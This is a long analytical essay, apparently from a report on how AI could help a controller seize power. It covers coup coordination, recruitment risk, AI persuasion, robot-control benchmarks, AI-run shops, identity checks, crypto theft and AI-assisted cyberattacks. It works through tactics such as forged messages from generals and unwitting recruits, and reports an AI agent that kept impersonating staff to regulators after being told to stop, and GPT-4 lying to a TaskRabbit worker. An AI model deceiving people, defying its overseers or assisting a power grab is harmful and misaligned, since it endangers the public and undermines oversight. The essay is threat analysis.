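Plotters may not need to change anyone's loyalties. In *Seizing Power*, the book behind Davidson's account of coups, Singh studied 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He argues that a coup is a *coordination game*, a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had mattered less than which side was likely to win.

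A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose an officer thinks a coup will succeed with probability *p*. Joining brings a gain *G* if it succeeds and a loss *L* if it fails, and staying out changes nothing. The officer should join if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If the loss from failure is nine times the gain from success, the officer must be 90% confident of success. Doubling the reward lowers the required confidence only to 82%. Winning the officer over to the cause also makes success worth more, so it would not achieve much either. But an officer whose estimate of the chance of success rises from 50% to 95% will join, even without liking the plotters any better.

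Staying out can also be dangerous, because winners often punish people who did not help them. If *K* is the penalty for having stayed out of a successful coup, the officer joins when *p*(*G* + *K*) > (1 − *p*)*L*. If *L* is nine times *G* and *K* is eight times *G*, the officer joins when more than 50% confident that the coup will succeed. Plotters therefore benefit from a reputation for revenge, as long as people believe they will win.

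The leaders of a coup are probably more willing to gamble than the officers they need. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk, and that this explains why about half of coups succeed. On the simple formula, leaders who act at even odds value success about as much as they fear failure. An officer who needs 90% confidence will not follow them unless the coup looks much safer to the officer than to its leaders.

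### Changing what officers expect

If this account is right, AI could help a controller more by changing what officers expect one another to do than by changing what they believe in. It could estimate which commanders would follow which others, and phone them all in the same minute. It could also forge messages that showed respected generals joining the coup. Whether a coup is winning is a question of fact, and the models in the experiments were best at supplying long lists of apparent facts.

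The Soviet coup of 1991, as Singh describes it, is a precedent for winning this way without much force. The plotters had far more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side spread false reports that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and called off the attack on the parliament.

Private conversations, however persuasive, are poorly suited to recruiting officers for a coup, because an AI that convinced 50 officers one by one would leave each of them unsure about the other 49. In Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh explains that officers must know that everyone else has heard the same message at the same time. A broadcast achieves this and a meeting can too, but social media doesn't. *Power Lies Trembling*, a review of Singh's book and two others, describes opening a meeting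 of generals with a few confident statements of support for a coup and then asking whether anyone objects, since people rarely want to be the first to take a side.

Broadcasts have also become less decisive. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station and announced their takeover, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. A controller would have to block or discredit every such channel, which takes hacking more than persuasion. Forged orders may also stop working once officers know that AI can imitate a general's voice, because they will distrust every unexpected call and probably stick to their standing orders. That would hurt an outsider but help a head of state, who gives the standing orders.

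Singh's theory also has weaknesses. Orbach notes that seven of the eight coups Singh examines closely took place in Ghana. He adds two cases in which loyalty mattered a great deal. The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 told their colleagues that the whole army was with them, but few could believe it once they knew Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers had begun to think the rebels would win, until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Australian Outlook adds that coups led by senior officers may succeed because those officers command more troops, not because they are better at shaping expectations. An AI could spread claims about who was winning, but it could not easily get people to believe them while a revered leader was alive and giving contrary orders.

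### One report in a hundred

Before the day of a coup, a controller who needs secret allies has to approach them, and anyone approached may tell the authorities. If each person has a chance *r* of reporting the approach, and people decide independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is 1 − (1 − *r*)*ⁿ*. There are no good figures for *r*, so 1% is only an assumption:

| Chance that one person reports | 10 approaches | 100 approaches | 1,000 approaches |
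|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

If each person approached has an independent 1% chance of exposing the plan, a controller who approaches 100 people has a 63% chance of being exposed. To keep the risk below 10%, the controller could approach at most ten people.

A better persuader needs to approach fewer people. Suppose a plot needs ten recruits and one person in ten agrees, so the controller must approach about 100 people. If an AI doubles the share who agree, the controller needs to approach only about 50, and the risk of exposure falls from 63% to 39%. If the AI also halves the chance that each person reports the plot, the risk falls to 22%. Many people would still not accept a one-in-five chance of prison before the plot had begun.

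The risk of exposure continues after people agree to help. If each of ten recruits has a 1% chance of talking in any given month, there is a 70% chance that at least one talks within a year. An AI that shortened the preparations from a year to a month would cut that risk to about 10%.

The calculation understates the controller's chances in one way, because the authorities may not believe or understand a report, and so may not act on it. It overstates them in other ways. Conversations with an AI leave records, and investigators who found one conversation could find the rest. People also talk to one another, so all the members of a close group may learn of an approach to one of them.

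### Recruits with nothing to report

A controller could lower the risk by choosing people more carefully. To make 100 approaches with only a 10% risk that anyone reports them, the chance of a report per approach must fall from 1% to about 0.1%. That might be possible if the AI first spent months on harmless conversation and raised the subject only with people who had shown they were unhappy with the government. A company whose chatbot many soldiers used would have an even better starting point, since people tell companion chatbots a lot about themselves. But the company would be spying on its own customers, and any employee who noticed could report the spying.

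An AI could also approach officers under a false identity, so that an officer who reported it would expose an invented person rather than the controller. But few officers would risk their lives for a stranger they could not identify, and any proof that the offer was serious would also help investigators. The experiments also tested persuasion only between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective within existing relationships, but an invented person would have to build those relationships from nothing.

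Recruits who do not know the real aim have little to report. A programmer might write navigation software for what looks like a delivery company, and someone an AI agent hires online may not know who the employer is. The controller can pay openly for such unwitting help, which works well for preparation but badly for anything plainly illegal. The Japanese rebels of February 1936 commanded more than a thousand soldiers, but the soldiers deserted once the rest of the army had turned against the revolt.

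The safest method is to recruit openly for a lawful purpose. A company can hire thousands of people, a party can enrol members, and either can lobby officials without giving anyone a crime to report. AI persuasion suits this method well because it works best when people already sympathize and the acts requested are small and legal, and a large movement depends on such acts. Even more simply, a president can appoint loyal people to posts that the law allows presidents to fill.

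Recruiting people openly for a lawful purpose only postpones the problem. They still have to decide what to do when they receive an unlawful order, and each will wonder what the others will do. By then they may have a career and friends in the organization, which makes them more likely to obey. Unless machines can do the work instead, the controller still depends on their decision, but has to make the unlawful request only once, when it may be too late for a report to matter.

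### Persuasion by the other side

Rivals and governments can also use AI to persuade people, and their task is easier. An officer who needs 90% confidence to join and has reached 92% will stay out if a warning lowers it to 88%. They can also give warnings in public, so that everyone knows everyone else has heard them.

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do can make it much less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points when people saw no notice and by 13.1 when a label told them they were talking to an AI. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included hiding its aim, the effect fell to 6.3 points. These people also supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

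A warning doesn't always work. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested an AI that argues people out of conspiracy theories, and found that announcing its intention to persuade did not make it noticeably less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr may have found otherwise because their participants learned that the chatbot had orders to hide its purpose, which is a better reason for distrust than an open intention to persuade. If so, exposure would be especially damaging to a plot. People's view of the source also matters, as *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found in an experiment on economic misconceptions.

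Exclusive access to a stronger model may help less with persuasion than with weapons design or trading. In the 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training made a model only 1.6 points more persuasive. Extra training in persuasion raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. Defenders with an older model could therefore argue nearly as well as the controller. A superhuman AI might find methods that nobody has tried, but there may also be a limit to how far any argument can persuade people.

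Defenders would be in a much weaker position if they relied on the controller's AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that supply persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions it will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to it. An official who suspected the head of an AI company of a plot might ask that company's assistant whether the evidence was serious. A government could reduce this danger cheaply by using models from several companies and letting outside experts inspect them.

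## Tests of AI designing and operating robots

A controller with obedient robots wouldn't need to persuade soldiers and factory workers. But someone has to design those robots, program them, and operate them in unfamiliar places. AI's progress on these three tasks is very uneven. It now programs an existing robot much faster than non-experts can, and can steer one around a room it has never seen, but it still fails at much of the work that depends on touch. There is less evidence that it can design a useful robot.

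### Programming a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 contest between two teams of four researchers, none of them robotics experts. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's handheld controller, then with their own control program, and finally with no human steering. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet.

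The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its advantage was largest in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed a false claim it read online, rejected the easiest method, and eventually needed a hint from the organizers. Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself. With only two teams, some of the difference may be due to who was on each.

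In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. Opus 4.7 took nine and a half minutes on the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. It still could not fetch the ball, because its program got the robot behind the ball but then knocked the ball off course. People using the handheld controller had fetched the ball with the same kind of robot by watching the ball and correcting their aim, so the fault was in the software, not the robot.

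Drones would be more useful to a controller than robot dogs. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes Drone-Bench, an Andon Labs test in which AI models write software that lets a small drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. The job has five parts: mapping the office from video, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, recognizing the person, and following them. Andon Labs' staff set the standard to beat by writing their own software with the help of coding agents.

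The best of the 15 models was Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. Its best runs met the standard on all five parts except mapping, and its average runs met it on three. When Anthropic tried the model's software on a real drone, the drone followed a person more closely than it did with the staff's software. But because the model's map was faulty, the drone mistook a wall for a doorway and flew into it. Anthropic expects that once a model can make the map, it will suddenly be able to do the whole job. That is plausible, although the test covered only one office, slow flight and a few people.

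### Steering a robot through an unfamiliar room

Early language models were bad at operating robots. *Butter-Bench* (2025), another Andon Labs test, had them use a small wheeled robot to do household errands such as passing someone the butter. A model could drive, turn, take photographs, consult a map and send messages. The best models scored 40%, compared with 95% for people who steered the robot from a computer in the same way.

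Those scores are more than a year old. At the time, a general model usually chose what to do, and specialized software worked out the movements. Much of that software uses *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. As late as July 2026, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that the best general model completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks when it moved a simulated arm itself.

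OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, was much better. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded 57% of the time on a different set of simulated tasks, twice the rate of the best vision-language-action model.

The newest models do better still, as long as the task needs little dexterity. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave each model five practice attempts at each of ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, then tested it on ten new scenes per task. The model could keep its notes and code from practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

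The same weakness appears in tests with real robot arms. In trials reported by Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 tries, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

General models are also too slow to keep a walking robot balanced. In the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), 30 seconds of simulated walking took 250 calls to the model, averaging 40 seconds each, so the researchers had to pause the simulation for nearly three hours in total. Real robots need a small, fast program to handle balance while the general model navigates. Such programs are widely available for commercial robot dogs, so the general model's slowness is a smaller obstacle than it sounds.

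Cost is a bigger problem. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, reports that the top language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks in a leading test on real robots. Each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, or $230 an hour. That is 23 times Todd's upper estimate of $10 an hour. At that price, replacing a $30-an-hour worker with a robot would lose money.

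Playground calculates that if the rapid progress since September lasts another year, the top model will finish nine in ten of these tasks, at three minutes and $12 each. The saving would come entirely from fewer failures, so an hour of robot control would cost as much as it does now. To compete with ordinary workers, the models would also have to become cheaper to run or much faster at each task.

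### Designing the machine itself

AI can already draw complicated machines. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a 3D model of a car transmission made by GPT-6 Astra, but the drawing does not show whether the gears would survive a year on the road.

A few researchers have built robots designed by software. In 2023, David Matthews, Sam Kriegman and colleagues presented a program that designed a walking robot in 26 seconds on a laptop. The program started with a plain block and tested each change of shape in simulation. The researchers then cast the design in silicone rubber, and the robot walked. In 2025, a team at MIT used generative AI to reshape parts of a jumping robot, which then jumped 41% higher than the version the team had designed itself.

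Both projects show that AI can search through shapes quickly, but people did most of the engineering. The walking robot was a small piece of rubber that moved when pumped with air, and it had no hands or battery. The MIT team had already decided what kind of robot to build and which parts the AI could change. A robot that could replace a soldier or a mechanic would also need motors, gearboxes, wiring, cooling, and parts that a supplier could make.

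A controller might not need a new design, though. They could avoid most of this work by buying ordinary drones or robots and giving them better software, and AI is strongest at software.

### What simulation leaves out

Simulation lets AI practise cheaply, because it can use thousands of virtual robots at once without damaging any hardware. It works best for teaching robots to move from place to place. Rivière and Denain (2026) point out in their review of robots' abilities, *Where Autonomy Works*, that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when grasping a glass.

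Contact is hard to simulate because a small error in position can cause a large error in force. When a robot presses on an object, the force is roughly *F* = *kx*, where *k* is the stiffness of the contact and *x* is how far the surfaces are squeezed together. If the robot is a tenth of a millimetre out of place, the force on a cushion with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre changes by only 0.1 newtons. The force on a metal part with a stiffness of 1 million newtons per metre changes by 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram object. A program trained in a slightly inaccurate simulator may therefore jam or break the part.

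Real places also contain things that nobody thought to simulate. When Berman and colleagues tested models on a real robot dog, one model saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door. No model completed a full loop of the office corridors. The researchers could run only a few such trials because a real robot can do only one at a time.

Wear takes time to measure. If a new gearbox must last 5,000 hours, running it continuously for that long takes 208 days, and testing a hundred gearboxes at once does not shorten the test. Engineers can shorten it by overloading the parts. A ball bearing's life falls with roughly the cube of its load, so a bearing that would last 208 days wears out in about 26 if the load is doubled. But overloading can also cause failures that would never happen in normal use.

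A superhuman engineer would probably get the gearbox right in fewer attempts. If it needed two rounds of testing instead of five, the total would fall from 130 days to 52. More thinking could eliminate further rounds, but the part would still need at least one real test before anyone could rely on it.

### A hundred steps in a row

A demonstration has to work once, but a factory has to work all day. If a production line has *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a product gets through without an error is *pⁿ*. For a line with 100 steps that makes 1,000 products a day:

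| Success rate per step | Chance of no error in 100 steps | Errors per day |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5,000 |
| 99% | 37% | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 100 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 10 |

The best robots reach the middle of this table only on simple, repetitive jobs. Rivière and Denain describe a robot that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. Roboticists told them that robots unloading boxes in warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9% of the time. On a set of harder tasks that included turning a key in a lock, another company's robots averaged about 52%.

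The formula understates the chance of a faultless product if robots can notice and correct their own mistakes. If they correct nine errors out of ten, a 99% success rate becomes 99.9%, and the chance of a faultless product rises from 37% to 90%. The formula also understates how many products could be faulty on a bad day, because robots that run the same software may all fail together when a supplier slightly changes the shape of a part.

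A factory with a few technicians can keep running despite ten errors a day, but in a factory with no staff, the robots must be able to clear every jam themselves. Individual failures matter less with drones, since losing one in ten does not stop the other nine. A controller could therefore have a usable drone force well before having a factory that runs without people.

Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models in situations designed to bring out failures. The models nearly always behaved safely when they answered in writing, but much less often when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. A controller who had tested an AI's obedience only in conversation would have little idea how it would behave with a weapon.

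### Software or hands

Roboticists disagree about whether control software was the main thing holding robots back. Butter-Bench and Project Fetch suggest that it was, since people did much better than AI with the same machines. Williams also describes a cheap robot arm, controlled by GPT-6 Astra, that painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge on its fifth try. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told him that a single large model could plausibly handle both reasoning and movement. If so, a better model could quickly make existing robots far more useful, and a controller with exclusive access to it would benefit first.

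Other researchers point to hands and touch. A pilot test in *VICTR* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra planned well but specialized robot software was better at physical execution. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a comparison on simulated robots in which four leading general models all did worse than a specialized one at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. Some of these failures were still software failures. One model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it badly, then lifted it easily once someone told it to use the handles.

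Training data for robots is also scarce. Language models learned from the enormous amount of text on the internet, but no comparable record exists for physical skills such as how hard to squeeze a tomato, so robots have to collect much of that data by doing the work. Self-driving cars show that this can succeed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls them a notable exception to robots' general difficulty with unstructured environments, but their developers spent well over a decade gathering experience on real roads.

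Maintenance may be the most serious gap for a controller who wants to do without workers. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings, but they can do little general repair even in highly controlled environments. The paper also finds that robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks, and that this share would take 40 years to reach 10% if prices fell as slowly as in the past. Mass production could lower prices much sooner, but people would still have to repair the robots.

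## AI agents in the world: hiring staff, passing identity checks and stealing

A controller will need people to repair its robots until robots can repair one another. AI agents can already find and hire people. In 2026, two agents advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and chose the staff for real businesses. In both cases, though, a company run by humans signed the lease and became the legal employer.

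### A shop and a café

Andon Labs, which also built Vending-Bench 2, leased a shop in San Francisco for three years and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. Luna's instructions were to open a store and make a profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, and commissioned a muralist. It also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Good Morning America reports that Luna admitted to being an AI when asked, but did not always volunteer this.

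The shop, Andon Market, opened in April and had made no profit by August. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon in September and found no other customers. Screens in the shop showed that $60,000 of the $100,000 was left. The shop's finances were probably worse than that, because two full-time clerks on the city's minimum wage of about $19 an hour would have cost more than $33,000 by then, not counting rent, stock or computing, and SFGate found that sales fell far short of the computing bill alone. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December 2, shows a screen in the shop with the figure $26,247.21 and no explanation. If that is the money left, the shop has lost money faster since September than it did before.

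Andon Labs' second business is a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini. Brooks (2026), in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. It posted jobs within days of receiving the lease and hired two baristas. By May 11, less than a month after opening, the café had taken in over $5,700. Less than $5,000 of its budget of more than $21,000 remained, but much of the spending was on one-time costs.

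Some of the café's income came from unusual deals. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* puts its first two weeks of revenue at 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Together they equal more than a quarter of the two weeks' revenue. A café known for its AI manager can attract such offers, but a controller who wanted to hide the AI could not. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the shop opened, Luna acknowledges that curiosity about AI will not sustain a three-year lease.

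Both businesses lose money mainly because of rent and wages, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese account of a post by Andon Labs. The company reports clear improvement with each new model and expects both businesses to become profitable eventually. Its vending machines became profitable by the end of 2025, which makes the forecast believable, but they have no staff to pay. In September, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for people who want to use Pion, the system behind both businesses, to hand a company over to agents with email, phone and banking access. A controller may therefore be able to get the tools for an AI-run business without building them.

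### What the humans did

Many of the agents' mistakes came from poor memory. Mona sometimes forgot what it had ordered, and once placed ten orders with the same supplier in 48 hours. It missed deadlines with its main wholesaler five times and had to buy emergency supplies at high prices. It also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded.

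Luna's memory failed more seriously with a worker who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and spent months giving warnings and arranging training. Andon Labs eventually asked it to look up its rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, which humans at the company reviewed and carried out. Stan quotes Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

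The staff also use their own judgment. Felix Carson, a clerk at Andon Market, sometimes ignores Luna's request to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly asked him to pick up a loose coaster that is actually an electrical cover built into the floor. According to Slashdot, he told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store himself and the AI had a checklist. He still called Luna a decent manager, and Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also describes the employees as satisfied.

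The shop's workers may be satisfied largely because of their contracts. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The people who took these jobs were trusting a company with human founders, and it's unclear how many would have accepted if an anonymous AI had promised to pay them. This matters little to a controller who owns a company, because the company can promise to pay them.

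Better models will probably fix the forgotten orders. By December, Luna was running on Claude Fable 5.2, a much stronger model than the Claude Sonnet 4.6 it had used in August. In the meantime, agents' errors may annoy outsiders. Mona sent suppliers repeated emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its mistakes. Its first application for outdoor seating included a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, argues that it is unethical to take up the time of people who never agreed to the experiment. Annoyed suppliers and puzzled officials would also be a practical problem for a controller who hopes to avoid notice.

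### Errands for hire

A controller may need someone for only an hour, to collect a package or photograph a building. In February 2026, a site called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents hire people for such tasks, and it soon listed tens of thousands of them. But these sign-ups are not evidence that agents are giving people work. Reece Rogers of *Wired* offered his services in the site's first weeks and earned nothing. Much of the work he found was publicity for AI start-ups. Use may have grown since then, but there is better evidence that agents can hire through ordinary job sites. Mona found its baristas through LinkedIn and Indeed, where millions of people already look for work.

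OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model got a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had poor eyesight. The test showed that a check meant to stop machines can fail if a machine can pay a person to pass it, though it did not show that GPT-4 could have hired anyone alone, because a researcher operated the website for it.

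Some people will also commit crimes for a stranger who pays. In March 2024, a group of men set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organizer, Dylan Earl, was a young British man whom the Russian mercenary group Wagner had recruited online. An AI could presumably send similar recruitment messages. But the police caught Earl within weeks, and in 2025 a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

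Earl's group was useful because almost anyone can start a fire. A coup needs particular people, such as the commander of a battalion near the capital, and a controller can't replace a commander who refuses by posting the job again. Luna's and Mona's staff did nothing like what such an ally would have to do. They worked legally for guaranteed wages and could ignore a foolish instruction without losing anything. So AI agents can easily hire staff, at least with a company's backing, but nobody has shown that they can recruit loyal allies.

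### Names, signatures and accounts

An AI working alone has trouble with any identity check. American banks must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number from each person who opens an account. For a company, they must generally also identify one person who controls it and anyone who owns at least a quarter of it. An AI has no identification number and cannot legally own a company.

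Mona faced the same difficulty in Stockholm, where most people prove who they are online with BankID, an electronic identity tied to a real person. According to Andon Labs, quoted by Willison, Mona could apply for the seating permit because the police website did not require BankID. In emails to the alcohol licensing department, Mona posed as an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human name faster. After the company told it to stop, it posed as another employee. Impersonation can get an AI past officials who don't check, but an AI that keeps lying to regulators after being told to stop is a danger to whoever is legally responsible for it.

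Contracts are less of an obstacle. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. The contract binds the person or company that uses the software. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might also allow a company that has no human members and whose founding agreement leaves every decision to software. That would matter to an AI without an owner, but a controller can form an ordinary company.

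Most of these obstacles disappear when a human signs for the AI:

| Check | With a human signing | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bank identity rules | The controller passes by telling the truth | The bank knows who controls the account and must report suspicious activity |
| Legal personhood | A company owns the property and employs the staff | Courts can hold the company responsible for what the AI does |
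| Bot detection at sign-up | The controller creates the account | The platform can still ban automated use |
| Spam filters | No change | Recipients' complaints still block the sender |
| Weapons licences | The controller can apply | The authorities can refuse, whoever fills in the form |

Spam filters work the same way whoever sends the messages, because they respond to how recipients react. Google tells anyone who sends bulk email to Gmail users to keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Some platforms are stricter about who is behind an account. Luna reported that it could not create accounts on communication sites such as the forum Hacker News, even with permission. A human employee could create an account in five minutes, but could not post thousands of messages a day there without looking like a bot.

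The controller gives up anonymity by signing. One person opening an account for one company would not attract interest, but the same name on 500 companies would. The controller could pay other people to sign, but each of them might tell someone about the arrangement.

North Korea's government places programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies, where they pose as residents of other countries and send their wages home. In one American case, they got jobs at more than 300 companies and earned over $17 million, enough to finance a small conspiracy for years. They needed an accomplice in Arizona, Christina Chapman, whom a court sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in 2025. An AI could also do the programming, and could hold several jobs at once without tiring. It would still need an accomplice like Chapman, or a controller willing to risk prison.

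### Stealing $1.5 billion

The agents in Make Me a Million-Bench failed at getting customers, but a thief doesn't need any. On February 21, 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, probably the largest such theft ever. Five days later, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) attributed it to North Korea. No superhuman AI was available at the time, so the theft shows how much a skilled human team could already steal in one day.

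On paper, $1.5 billion is a great deal of hardware. At $100,000 each, it would buy 15,000 humanoid robots, nearly as many as the world made in 2025. But a robot maker would want to know who was paying, and anyone can follow stolen cryptocurrency from one account to the next, because the ledger of transactions is public. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published estimates of where the money was:

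| Share of the stolen funds | March 20, 2025 | April 21, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators could still trace | 88.9% | 68.6% |
| Investigators had lost track of | 7.6% | 27.6% |
| Frozen | 3.5% | 3.8% |

Two months after the theft, investigators had lost track of nearly $400 million and exchanges had frozen only about $50 million. Tracing slowed the thieves but didn't stop them. To turn the untraceable money into ordinary cash, they still had to find buyers, who usually demand a discount for the risk.

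Cryptocurrency is easier to steal than money in banks because nobody can reverse a completed transfer. In 2016, hackers whom American prosecutors later linked to North Korea tried to take nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank. Banks blocked most of the payments, and the thieves kept about $81 million.

Private thieves have a harder time than North Korea's hackers, whose government protects them. In 2016, Ilya Lichtenstein stole almost 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. Over the next five years, he and his wife, Heather Morgan, moved about a fifth of it out of the original account, but they could spend hardly any of the money, even once it was worth billions. The authorities arrested them in 2022 and seized the remaining 94,000 bitcoin, by then worth $3.6 billion.

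AI could speed up both the stealing and the laundering, and a superhuman hacker might break into systems that no human team could. But the amount it could steal is limited unless it can also get past banks' defenses. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that thieves stole about $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency worldwide in 2025. The slow path in Binder's model requires investing almost nine times as much, 0.1% of US output, in an automated industry each year. Theft on that scale would also frighten customers into moving their money and governments into shutting down exchanges.

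Theft is therefore most useful for starting a small conspiracy. Even $10 million would pay for computers, staff and a few thousand cheap drones. The head of a large AI company can raise far more legally and would lose everything if investigators traced a theft to the company. The outsider with a copied model has the most to gain from stealing, but has no state to protect them if they are caught.

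### Attacks with AI agents

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services. The ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000, but Anthropic did not report how much the criminal received. The agent allowed one person to do work that would previously have needed a team.

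Official warnings became much more urgent in autumn 2026. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The agency judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new type of attack. It also judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

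Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is at least seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but a breach report doesn't establish that, and some of the rise could come from victims being more alert. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026).

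These statements describe humans who use AI for their own ends, as a controller would. They give the number of attacks and breaches but not the money stolen, so we can't tell from them whether AI has made theft more profitable. If cheap open models are enough for most of the attacks, a controller doesn't need exclusive access to a model to steal, but must compete with many other thieves for poorly defended targets. So many attacks also push banks and companies to improve their defences. A controller with a much stronger model might still get through, and investigators busy with hundreds of cruder attacks might struggle to notice.

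### The cases nobody hears about

Andon Labs publishes its agents' mistakes because its experiments are designed to find them. A controller who used AI to hire staff or steal money would publish nothing, and the public would hear of the attempt only if it went wrong. Known cases therefore overrepresent clumsy attempts.

The bias can be large. Suppose that 100 clumsy people and 20 skilled ones use AI to steal, and that investigators expose 90% of the clumsy thieves but only 10% of the skilled ones. The public then learns of 92 thieves, of whom two are skilled. Skilled thieves make up about 2% of the exposed cases but about 17% of all the thieves. Nobody knows the true rates of exposure, so nobody can correct for the bias.

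An officer who has secretly promised to help a controller would not appear in any news report either, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that AI can't recruit allies. It is somewhat stronger evidence against large networks of such officers, because each recruit makes exposure more likely.

Secrecy also becomes harder when the controller starts to use what they have gained. Lichtenstein and Morgan avoided arrest for more than five years, but they left most of the stolen bitcoin untouched. A controller would have to spend the money on people and machines.

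## What frontier AI companies have gained and how states have responded

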